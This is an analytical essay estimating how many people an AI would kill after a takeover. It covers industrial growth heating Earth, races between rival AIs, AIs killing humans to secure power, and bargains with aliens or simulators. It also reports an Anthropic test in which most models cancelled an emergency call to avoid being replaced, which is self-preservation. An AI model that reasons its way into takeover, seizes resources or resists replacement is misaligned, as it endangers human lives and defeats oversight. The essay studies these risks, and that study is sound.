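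Sheltering everyone would delay the AI much less than preserving Earth. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people takes about 8 × 10¹³ watts, or 8% of the power of an industry using 10¹⁵ watts. Suppose the AI gives up 8% of its factories at that point to build and supply the shelters, then keeps expanding on Earth without restriction. Making up the missing 8% takes about an eighth of a doubling time. That is six weeks if industry doubles every year, less than four days if it doubles every month, and 20 hours if it doubles every week. Preserving Earth by moving ten doublings to space would delay the AI about 40 times as long, by five doubling times, if each doubling takes 50% longer there.

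This gives an AI that cares only slightly about people a strong reason to choose shelters. It also has a reason to save fewer people. An AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction could keep 10,000 people in a shelter that used 100 million watts, while almost everybody else died. The delay would be about five seconds, even if its industry doubled only once a year.

By Bostrom's figures, running eight billion uploaded minds would use less than a millionth of a billionth of the computing power available around a single star. Nearly all the effort would go into scanning the brains, which nobody can yet do. An AI could also store the scans and never run them, for example because it hoped to sell them to aliens later.

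Many people would not regard a copy of their brain as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if it happens without the person's consent and they would still object after thinking it over. An AI could choose the option that delayed it least, keep a perfect record of every human mind, and still have killed most of humanity by his definition.

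## When speed matters more than total resources

If an AI had no rivals, delaying for a month would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. If several AIs were competing, one that slowed down to protect Earth would also lose resources to the others. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He wrote that growing a couple of days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run but could win one of them a much larger share.

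### Two equal rivals

Suppose two AIs have industries of the same size. One stops growing for *t* days to protect Earth, while the other keeps doubling every *T* days. The AI that paused is left with a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(t/T)).

If the pause and the doubling time are both 30 days, the rival doubles once and the share held by the AI that paused falls from a half to a third. If industry doubles every seven days, the rival grows nearly twentyfold during the same pause and that share falls to about 5%.

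| Doubling time | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| 7 days | 42.6% | 4.9% |
| 1 day | 11.1% | about a billionth |

A couple of days would therefore decide the outcome only if industry doubled in about a day, or if the AIs were already at war. But even if industry doubled only once a year, an AI with a rival would lose nearly 3% of what it would have owned by pausing for 30 days. That is more than a billion times the share of galaxies it would lose by pausing that long without a rival.

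The formula assumes that both AIs grow equally fast whenever they are growing, that the one that paused never catches up, and that the size of each industry determines how much of everything else its owner gets. These assumptions are plausible within the solar system, where the larger industry could claim Mercury and the best places near the Sun. They are less plausible for other galaxies, because a probe sent to Andromeda a month after a rival's would still arrive first if it were faster by one part in 30 million.

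War could make the loss much worse. In a simple model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, a side with twice as many equally good fighters wins with 87% of them left, so an AI whose share had fallen to a third might soon lose that too.

A large lead would make pausing safer. If industry doubles every 30 days, an AI with 64 times the industry of its only rival would drop from 98.5% of the total to 97% by pausing for 30 days. Soares told Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage.

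The loss also depends on what the AI tries to protect. If it preserved Earth by building in space, and each doubling took 50% longer there, it would double fewer than seven times while a rival on Earth doubled ten times. It would then own about 9% of their combined industry. It would lose much less by sheltering everyone. If the two AIs used 10¹⁵ watts between them, the shelters would take 16% of one AI's power and reduce its share from 50% to about 46%. A shelter for 10,000 people would take less than a millionth of its power.

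In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists such a race as a case where an AI's slight concern for people might not save them, provided that keeping them alive would take a substantial part of each AI's resources. By the figures above, preserving Earth clearly would and sheltering everyone probably would, but preventing extinction would not. In a race, AIs that care slightly about people could therefore let billions die while keeping a few thousand alive.

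### Would the AIs agree to protect Earth?

One AI can't keep Earth cool by itself, because its rival's factories heat the same planet. If it limited its own factories, it would lose part of its share and people would die anyway.

Suppose each AI values human survival as much as it values a share *h* of all the resources. The table shows what one AI gets if the pause and the doubling time are both 30 days.

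| | The other AI pauses | The other AI keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| This AI pauses | ½ + *h* | ⅓ |
| This AI keeps growing | ⅔ | ½ |

If the other AI keeps growing, this one does better by growing too. If the other pauses, this one still does better by growing unless *h* is more than a sixth. The two could therefore destroy Earth's climate even though each would have preferred that both pause, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they could rely on each other to pause, both would do so as long as *h* exceeded about 10⁻¹¹, the share of the galaxies that each would lose by waiting. Whether the AIs can trust each other therefore matters far more than whether they care about people slightly or moderately.

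One reader of Soares's post expected competing AIs to reach a deal, since AIs can trade unless their goals are directly opposed. If two AIs agreed to divide everything equally, however much each had built, neither would gain by racing, so the deal wouldn't have to limit how fast they grew. They might enforce it by jointly building a new AI that pursued both sets of goals, then handing their factories over to it.

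Cheating on a limit to growth would be hard to hide, because factories give off heat. If both AIs had agreed to stop at 10¹⁵ watts, a secret industry a tenth of that size would release five times as much heat as humanity does now. Satellites could detect that, though software and plans would be much easier to hide. With seven-day doublings, an AI that cheated for one day before its rival noticed and started growing again would raise its share from 50% to 52.5%. Even that small gain could tempt an AI with only a slight concern for people, so the agreement would need a penalty as well as inspections.

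Another reader saw no reason why AIs should find it easier to cooperate with each other than people do. Political scientists who study war have found that bargains are fragile when power shifts quickly, because the side that will soon be stronger can't easily promise not to use its strength. This problem would be extreme for two industries that doubled every week. Levin, who wrote an online response to Greenblatt's notes, also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh consequences so carefully. He argues that when present AIs defy people, they have usually started hallucinating or taken on a malicious persona. An AI like that might not keep an agreement even if doing so was in its interest.

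Rivals sometimes agree to leave a place alone. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries banned military bases from Antarctica and allowed each other to inspect their stations. But they gave up little, since nobody had a profitable use for the continent. AIs competing for Earth's metal and energy would have more reason to cheat on such an agreement.

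Agreement is also harder to reach among many AIs. If nine out of ten equal AIs paused for 30 days and the tenth kept doubling every week, its share would rise from 10% to 68%. Greenblatt expects rapid industrial growth to go ahead even if only some AIs want it, unless the others coordinate or fight to stop it.

Even a successful deal between AIs might not protect people. The reader who expected AIs to trade added that they could "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another participant compared them to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly but still conquered everyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa with no African representatives present. Someone objected that AIs could trade with people too, especially if people had their own AI tools. Trade would protect people only while they had something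 to offer, such as labour or control of the power stations.

People might not need to take part in the negotiations if one of the AIs cared about them. Once the AIs could make reliable deals, that AI could offer the others a share of the galaxies in return for sparing Earth. A fair share for a month's delay would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies. If none of the AIs cared about people or had a practical reason to protect them, a deal would end the race but leave Earth unprotected.

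### People as builders of a rival

Soares gives another reason why an indifferent AI would kill people. People who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than making all the AI's infrastructure safe against whatever people built next, or monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt while they tried to evade it.

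A commenter replied that the AI could afford several superintelligent guards for each person. The guards could also run the places where people lived, and the commenter expected them to cost little compared with the energy that human bodies use. That is plausible for guards that exist only as software, if they are as efficient as a human brain, which runs on about 20 of the body's 100 watts. Robots would need more. Using Binder's figure of 1,000 watts for a robot's body, ten robot guards for each of eight billion people would need

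8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 1,000 W = 8 × 10¹³ W,

or one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. The commenter's claim that the guards would cost less than a trillionth of the AI's resources therefore holds even for an AI that never leaves the solar system.

The AI might not need to watch everyone. Building a superintelligence with today's methods takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so the AI could take over the few factories that make those chips and monitor large computers. This would become less reliable if people learned to build powerful AI with ordinary hardware.

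Another reader doubted that people would be much of a threat, because a superintelligence would be far better than people at building another superintelligence. A rough calculation supports this doubt. Suppose people secretly ran a rival AI in a 100-megawatt data centre while the first AI controlled all of today's industry. The rival would be almost 18 doublings behind, or about four months if both doubled every week, and it would not catch up unless it grew faster. But it could do damage without catching up, and a third AI might offer to help it.

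The remaining risk could therefore matter more than the guards' energy use. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce its chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If serious trouble meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion risk would be as bad for the AI as a delay of about five years. A completely indifferent AI would still compare that risk with the risk of trying to kill everyone, which might provoke the resistance it wanted to avoid.

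### An AI that isn't secure yet

A superintelligence can spare the energy to guard people once it controls the Sun's output, but not when it has only just begun to take over. The table shows what one 1,000-watt robot guard per person would use.

| Power the AI controls | Share used by the guards |
|---|---|
| Today's industry, 2 × 10¹³ W | 40% |
| An industry on Earth using 10¹⁵ W | 0.8% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

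An AI in the middle of a takeover is also in more danger from people, who may still have armies and be able to cut off its electricity. Let *s* be the amount by which killing people would raise its chance of gaining or keeping power. If losing that power means losing everything, the earlier condition for sparing people becomes

v > (g − c) + d + s.

If killing people raised the AI's chance of victory by one percentage point, *s* would be 0.01, about 600 million times what the AI would lose from a month's delay without rivals. An AI that cared enough about people to wait a month for them might still kill them to make its victory slightly more likely. For a secure AI, *s* could be less than a billionth, so the same slight concern might be enough for it to spare them.

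Killing people could also make an early AI less likely to win, because it would lose the workers who run its power stations. Greenblatt also notes that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. In that case *s* is negative, and people are safer than if the AI ignored them. The most dangerous time may come after robots have replaced human workers but before the AI is safe from human armies.

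Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, since it would find it harder to take over without causing mass deaths. A failed takeover could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from a catastrophe. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat.

An AI fighting for control of Earth couldn't yet use most of the solar system, so the abundant resources there would do little to restrain it.

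### Would people fight back before Earth became too hot?

Levin thinks it unlikely that people would die as an accidental result of industrial growth. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore expects either few deaths or near-total extinction.

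He compares human defences to hospitals in a pandemic. Working hospitals keep deaths low, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. Similarly, an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow. People who had lost their armies, electricity and factories would have little left to protect them.

Levin argues that billions would die by accident only if the AI had an oddly balanced attitude to people, caring enough to take power without killing them, even if that was harder, but too little to mind if its factories killed them later. Levin underestimates the practical reasons for a bloodless takeover. An indifferent AI might avoid violence because it needed workers or didn't want to provoke a war, and those reasons would disappear once it had robots and full control. People could then die from the heat even though the AI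 had never cared about them or wanted them dead.

His argument also depends on people noticing the danger while they can still act. If industry doubled every year, it would take seven to ten years to reach the energy use that would eventually make much of Earth too hot, and people would see the factories spreading long before they felt the heat. If it doubled every month, it would take less than a year. Governments often need longer than that to agree on a treaty, and by the end of that period they would face an industry hundreds of times larger than today's.

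A Dyson swarm would give even less useful warning. The Sun's brightness naturally varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, so most people would hardly notice a swarm that dimmed it by the same amount. But that swarm would collect about 19 billion times the power that human industry uses now. Astronomers might spot the work on Mercury earlier, but stopping it would require sending something to Mercury that the AI couldn't destroy.

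People don't always resist slow damage even when they understand it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, although scientists had warned governments about global warming by then. The fuels were useful, the harm built up gradually, and no country could stop it alone. Automated factories that made people richer in their first few years might be just as hard to oppose.

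People have also acted on damage they couldn't see. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases responsible. But those governments still controlled the factories that made the gases. After an AI takeover, people might measure the damage just as accurately but have no way to stop the factories.

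## Whether an AI would pay a very small price to spare humanity

People who can't stop an AI's factories survive only if the AI decides to spare them. A patient AI with no rivals would give up only a tiny share of its resources to spare them. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks an AI with no interest in people would keep that share anyway.

### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares Earth's share of the sunlight with $77 from Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Even if Arnault threw his fortune away in random payments of that size, he could make only

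$170 billion ÷ $77 ≈ 2.2 billion payments.

Arnault could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion different things, so any particular one would probably get nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that where Arnault's money goes depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on how wealthy he is.

Some readers thought Arnault was a bad example. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so it would have been correct to expect him to spare something for the less fortunate. Another put his gifts at around $100 million, more than a million times the sum in the example. A third recalled that an earlier version of the essay, about Bill Gates, had answered this objection by saying that Gates gives away money for his own purposes, which don't include you. That answer works, but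 it makes the argument depend entirely on whether the AI's purposes include people.

One point made in the same discussion was that a stranger who wants $77 is asking for a gift, while humanity would be asking to keep sunlight it already has. Most people think it is worse to take a poor family's house than to refuse them a present of the same value. An AI would treat taking and refusing to give differently only if it had learned that distinction from people.

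### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee trade

People might instead trade their labor to the AI for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might get $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

People who expect a superintelligence to trade with humanity often appeal to comparative advantage. This principle, from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently.

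| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia bakes 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries end up with the same meals for less work.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania's people stay alive and keep their land whatever happens, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains by feeding them. Growing one person's food under lamps takes about 10,000 watts, which could instead run ten robots day and night at Binder's figure of 1,000 watts each. The AI gains by giving that person a job if it is going to feed them anyway, but if it can choose, it will prefer the robots unless the person's work is worth more than that of all ten.

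When workers cost more than their replacements, their numbers can fall sharply, as happened with horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors did the same work for less than it cost to keep the animals, even though the animals could pull ploughs as well as before. Soares adds that people keep the remaining horses mainly because they like them.

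Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of America, where the land was often worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners could sell them. Comparative advantage protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more by trading with it than by robbing it. That might be true for people while an AI still needed human workers.

### What people pay for things they barely value

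Christiano thinks human societies are a better guide than one billionaire. The world produces goods and services worth roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of its resources is

$100 trillion × 10⁻¹² = $100 a year.

He thinks most societies would spend much more than this on many minor concerns, such as avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also believes humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources, or $100 million a year, on protecting what weaker creatures want. That seems a safe claim, since common estimates put worldwide spending on nature conservation at around $100 billion a year, although much of it also benefits people.

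One participant in the debate replied that the same societies spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal welfare. A stronger desire can easily outweigh a small wish to be kind. But giving up meat would be a real sacrifice for many people, so this spending doesn't show how they would act if kindness cost them a trillionth of their income.

The argument about chimpanzees in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar weakness. Protecting all the chimpanzees' forest would cost far more than $100 a year, and if that were enough, somebody would already have paid it. The people who clear the forest are also rarely the ones who donate to save it, whereas a single AI in control of everything would make both decisions. The comparison is more worrying if an AI would have to give up a lot to spare people, for example in a race between AIs.

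### Slight concern acquired in training

Christiano mainly hopes that AIs will pick up a little of what he calls kindness, meaning concern for what existing weak beings want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness, so he sees no basis for confidence that AIs will have a million times less. Today's models learn by imitating human writing, and companies then reward them for treating people well. Training also puts little pressure on models to lose a concern so slight that it almost never affects the results.

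Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on many accidents of history, including that our ancestors traded favours, lived among relatives, and understood other people by imagining being in their place. He thinks training an AI is very unlikely to reproduce them all. Christiano replied that if ten separate accidents each made humans kinder, other minds would probably have some accidents of their own that made them kinder. His argument works if each accident adds a little kindness by itself, but not if kindness requires most of them together.

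Christiano concedes that AIs differ from humans in an important way, because evolution shaped human feelings before people became clever enough to do without them, while companies will keep training AIs as the AIs grow more capable. If kindness regularly made results worse, training might eventually remove it. He still thinks the chance that AIs would be slightly kind is around 50%, or somewhat lower, and that a figure near zero is absurd.

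Human kindness is also uneven. Another participant noted that humans produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people followed each. An AI that copied human values could also copy the habit of excluding outsiders.

Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about humanity is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general, because the main difficulty is getting it to care about the right thing and to keep caring as it becomes far more capable and rethinks its own goals. Deciding how much it should care is comparatively easy, so engineers who could reliably produce a trillionth of the right concern could probably produce the full amount.

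This argument is strong against expecting engineers to guarantee that an AI cares slightly about humans, but weaker against such concern arising by chance. Christiano points out that kindness evolved in humans without anyone designing for it. During their exchange, Soares moved a little toward Christiano's view, allowing at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing people alive and change them to suit itself.

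Respect for existing beings would protect people better than a general liking for humans. An AI that only liked having happy humans around could kill the present ones and create happier replacements. Greenblatt argues that people don't usually think this way, since even those who mainly want as much happiness as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. A critic doubted that an AI would keep this respect after long reflection, because it might find no reason to favour people alive now over those it could create. Christiano thinks this conclusion is unusual and that most people would reject it however long they thought about it.

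### How current models treat human life

Experiments on existing models give mixed evidence. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test in which an executive at a fictional firm planned to replace the AI. The executive was dying in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models tested, which came from several companies, were willing to cancel it. Anthropic considered the situation extremely contrived. The test also set the AI's goals against one person's life, and an AI deciding whether to give up a trillionth of its resources would face a very different choice.

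In 2025, researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety reported how AI models answered many questions about which of two outcomes they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. But forced choices produce a ranking even when a model has no settled view, and a model's answers may not match what it does.

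In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares described a mismatch between chatbots' knowledge and their behavior. When asked, chatbots say that someone with signs of psychosis needs sleep more than flattery, but some have encouraged the delusions in real conversations.

He also explained why good behaviour today proves little. A model that cares about people and a model with other drives that happen to make it helpful in training would act the same for now. He compared the second model to early humans, whose taste for sweet and fatty food kept them healthy until people invented junk food. The same argument weakens the evidence from the bad results, since training and reflection could change a cruel model as much as a kind one on its way to superintelligence.

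### Trade with aliens and bargains without contact

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else would pay it to. It could meet aliens who wanted humans to exist, and sell them living people or stored scans of human brains. One commenter compared this to paying a dollar a year to keep an inherited work of art in case a buyer turns up.

Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell scans of human brains to aliens, but he doesn't find this very comforting, since most people would call it death. The aliens would also have to want these particular humans rather than create other happy beings themselves.

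Reputation might matter as well. A commenter on the Arnault essay asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. An AI that had killed its creators might similarly seem a dangerous partner to any powerful aliens it met. Someone objected that a superintelligence would see people as a kind of rock, unable to make bargains, so killing them would break no agreement. But its future partners might disagree, and the AI could guard against that risk with a tiny share of its resources.

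An AI might also spare humanity because of acausal trade, a proposed bargain between parties that never communicate. Suppose a distant civilisation has kept control of its own AIs and wants people everywhere to survive. It decides to make some paperclips for any AI that values paperclips and spares its creators, even one it can never contact. If such an AI can predict this decision, it can expect more paperclips to exist if it spares them. The bargain works only if each side can predict the other well and the AI values paperclips it will never see.

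Another version uses simulations. The same civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat people well. Let *p* be the probability an AI gives to being in such a test, and *R* the reward, as a share of what it would otherwise own. It does better by sparing people when

p × R > cost of sparing.

If sparing humanity delayed an AI by a month, the AI would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the resources it could otherwise obtain. A one-in-a-million chance that it is being tested, with a reward of one part in 10,000 of those resources for sparing humanity, gives an expected gain of 10⁻¹⁰, which is enough to outweigh the loss.

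But the AI has to consider every other test that somebody might run. Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for sparing humanity rather than for building giant gold obelisks. If some simulators reward an AI for sparing people and others reward it for using every resource, the incentives could cancel out. Greenblatt expects that only a tiny fraction of civilisations would need to offer rewards for sparing people. One of his readers expects that too few civilisations will have kept control of AI to offer much.

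Christiano also mentions an argument in which an AI treats its own decision as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will decide. If it is considerate towards what others value, they are probably considerate towards what it values. Soares says the argument has looked like nonsense whenever he has examined it.

These proposals carry much of the weight in Greenblatt's optimism. In a discussion of his notes, he put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind at roughly 50%. His overall estimate for some slight motivation to keep people alive is 85%. If kindness and trade are independent, trade must have a 70% chance of providing that motivation:

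1 − 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.85.

Someone who gives no weight to aliens or simulations should therefore use a figure closer to 50%. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave much lower figures: 1% for concern from training, 1% for bargains with people in other versions of history, and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens.

### Many goals, one of them unlimited

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast unlimited goals with a diver's desire for oxygen, which is desperate when oxygen runs short but goes away once there is plenty. Most people's wish for a better world has no such limit, so someone with both desires can always use more resources.

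Suppose an AI has 100 independent goals, and each has a 99% chance of being one it can fully satisfy. The chance that it can satisfy all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

which leaves a 63% chance of at least one unlimited goal. But the same calculation supports Christiano, who thinks that a messy collection of goals gives kindness more chances to appear. If each goal has a 1% chance of being a concern for people, there is also a 63% chance of at least one such concern.

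Yudkowsky and Soares would object to using 1% both times, because many goals can never be fully satisfied, such as always wanting to be more certain that a car is still red, but few goals require living people. That objection is reasonable, but it bears on how likely an AI is to care about people, not on whether its other goals are unlimited. An AI could have unlimited goals and also care about people, in which case it would fill the galaxies and still set aside a little for humanity.

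They also warn that an AI might kill everyone even if it needed only a few solar systems. It would start on Earth, and an indifferent AI wouldn't bother to protect the place where it built its first factories.

### From caring slightly to spending slightly

Even an AI that cared about people might not give up any resources to spare them. One critic of Greenblatt compared an AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. She buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit money on apples. By Ord's count, a billionth of the galaxies within reach is about 20 galaxies, and an AI might always prefer having those galaxies to sparing humanity.

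Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever one owns, however much that is. Under this definition the AI would give up the resources needed to spare humanity, but the definition assumes what the critic wanted him to show. His 85% estimate is therefore for a kind of concern where the amount the AI would give up grows with what it owns. People often have this kind of concern for strangers, but nobody knows how often AIs would.

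The AI might also care about Earth in a way that competes with human survival. Christiano suggests it could want to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre. Another participant imagined an AI with a minor wish to maximise Earth's economic growth or fill the planet with law-abiding inhabitants. If a tiny motive is enough to make an AI save people, motives like these are also enough to make it kill them. Greenblatt points out that an AI could use Earth for something else and keep people alive elsewhere, but this assumes the AI also wants them alive.

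The AI might also never get round to sparing humanity. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely minor aims well when those aims are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

One commenter claimed that merely considering how much sunlight to leave for humanity would use more resources than the AI could gain from the result. This is almost certainly wrong. If the AI assigned the equivalent of 1,000 human brains to the question for a year, they would use

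1,000 × 20 W × 3.2 × 10⁷ s ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ J,

which today's industry uses in about a thirtieth of a second. Acting on the answer would take far more effort than finding it.

Timing is a more serious problem. An AI could postpone most minor aims until it owned a galaxy, but it would have to protect people while it might still have rivals.

Finally, the AI might care about people in a distorted way. Soares told Greenberg that humans cared a little about wolves and ended up breeding them into dogs. He expects that people with enough technology would also edit nature, for example by removing parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked people could prefer to keep an altered version of them.

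Yudkowsky and Soares give seven examples of an AI that wants free people to get what they want in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. One AI grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. A third governs forever by the values of the 2020s. Christiano finds it odd to expect such results from an AI that is trying to help, because a helper who learns that people hate the plan would normally change it. Soares worries more that people would approve a plan one step at a time until they reached a result they would have rejected at the start.

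At least four of the seven examples leave people physically alive, so they concern the quality of survival more than its likelihood. Some of those lives could be worse than death. A commenter on the Arnault essay complained that people who expect AIs to care slightly rarely mention this possibility.

### Forecasts of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt combines these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. All his figures assume a takeover has already happened. He counts the outcome as extinction only if the takeover kills everyone within 300 years.

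He starts with the 85% chance that the AI has a slight motivation to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that this isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against others, or fails to act on it. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, for which the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. That cuts the 20% to 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which helps a little more.

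This leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 15%, but it matches the chance that the AI has no motivation to spare anybody. He estimates that industrial growth kills about 30% of people on average.

Two other dangers remain. The AI might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, which Greenblatt thinks has a 4% chance of causing extinction. If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. If the three dangers are independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all is

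0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78.

The resulting 22% chance of extinction is close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed is

25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he gives as 50%.

The first guess matters most, so the table varies only that one. It assumes that industry kills everyone if the AI has no motivation to spare them. The last row uses roughly the middle of the 10 to 15% range that Greenblatt's sceptical reader gave.

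| Chance of a slight motivation | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 12% | 89% | 93% |

Most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists could therefore come from this one number, for which nobody has good evidence.

Other forecasts use different conditions and measure different things.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
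|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | AI takeover |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | AI takeover |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant; 8% that between 1% and 99% die; 63% that fewer than 1% die | None: includes futures without a takeover |
| Levin | About 89% of people die on average | AI takeover |
| Soares | Near-certain extinction | Someone builds superintelligence soon with methods like today's |

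Christiano's 50% could mean far fewer deaths than Greenblatt's similar figure. If two billion of the world's eight billion people died in half of all takeovers and no one died in the rest, the average share killed would be 12.5%. Christiano also thinks war between AIs, a weak AI's struggle for control, and goals that conflict with human survival are each more likely than complete indifference to cause deaths.

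Levin's first forecast seems much more hopeful than his second because it includes futures in which people keep control. Suppose all the takeovers fall within his first two groups, which add up to 37%, and that half of humanity dies on average in the second. The share killed after a takeover is then

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%,

the figure he gives. He expects few outcomes in between, and compares them to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. But a crash doesn't choose how many people survive, and an AI could. If it cared just enough to shelter 10,000 people and let everyone else die, Levin would count the result together with extinction.
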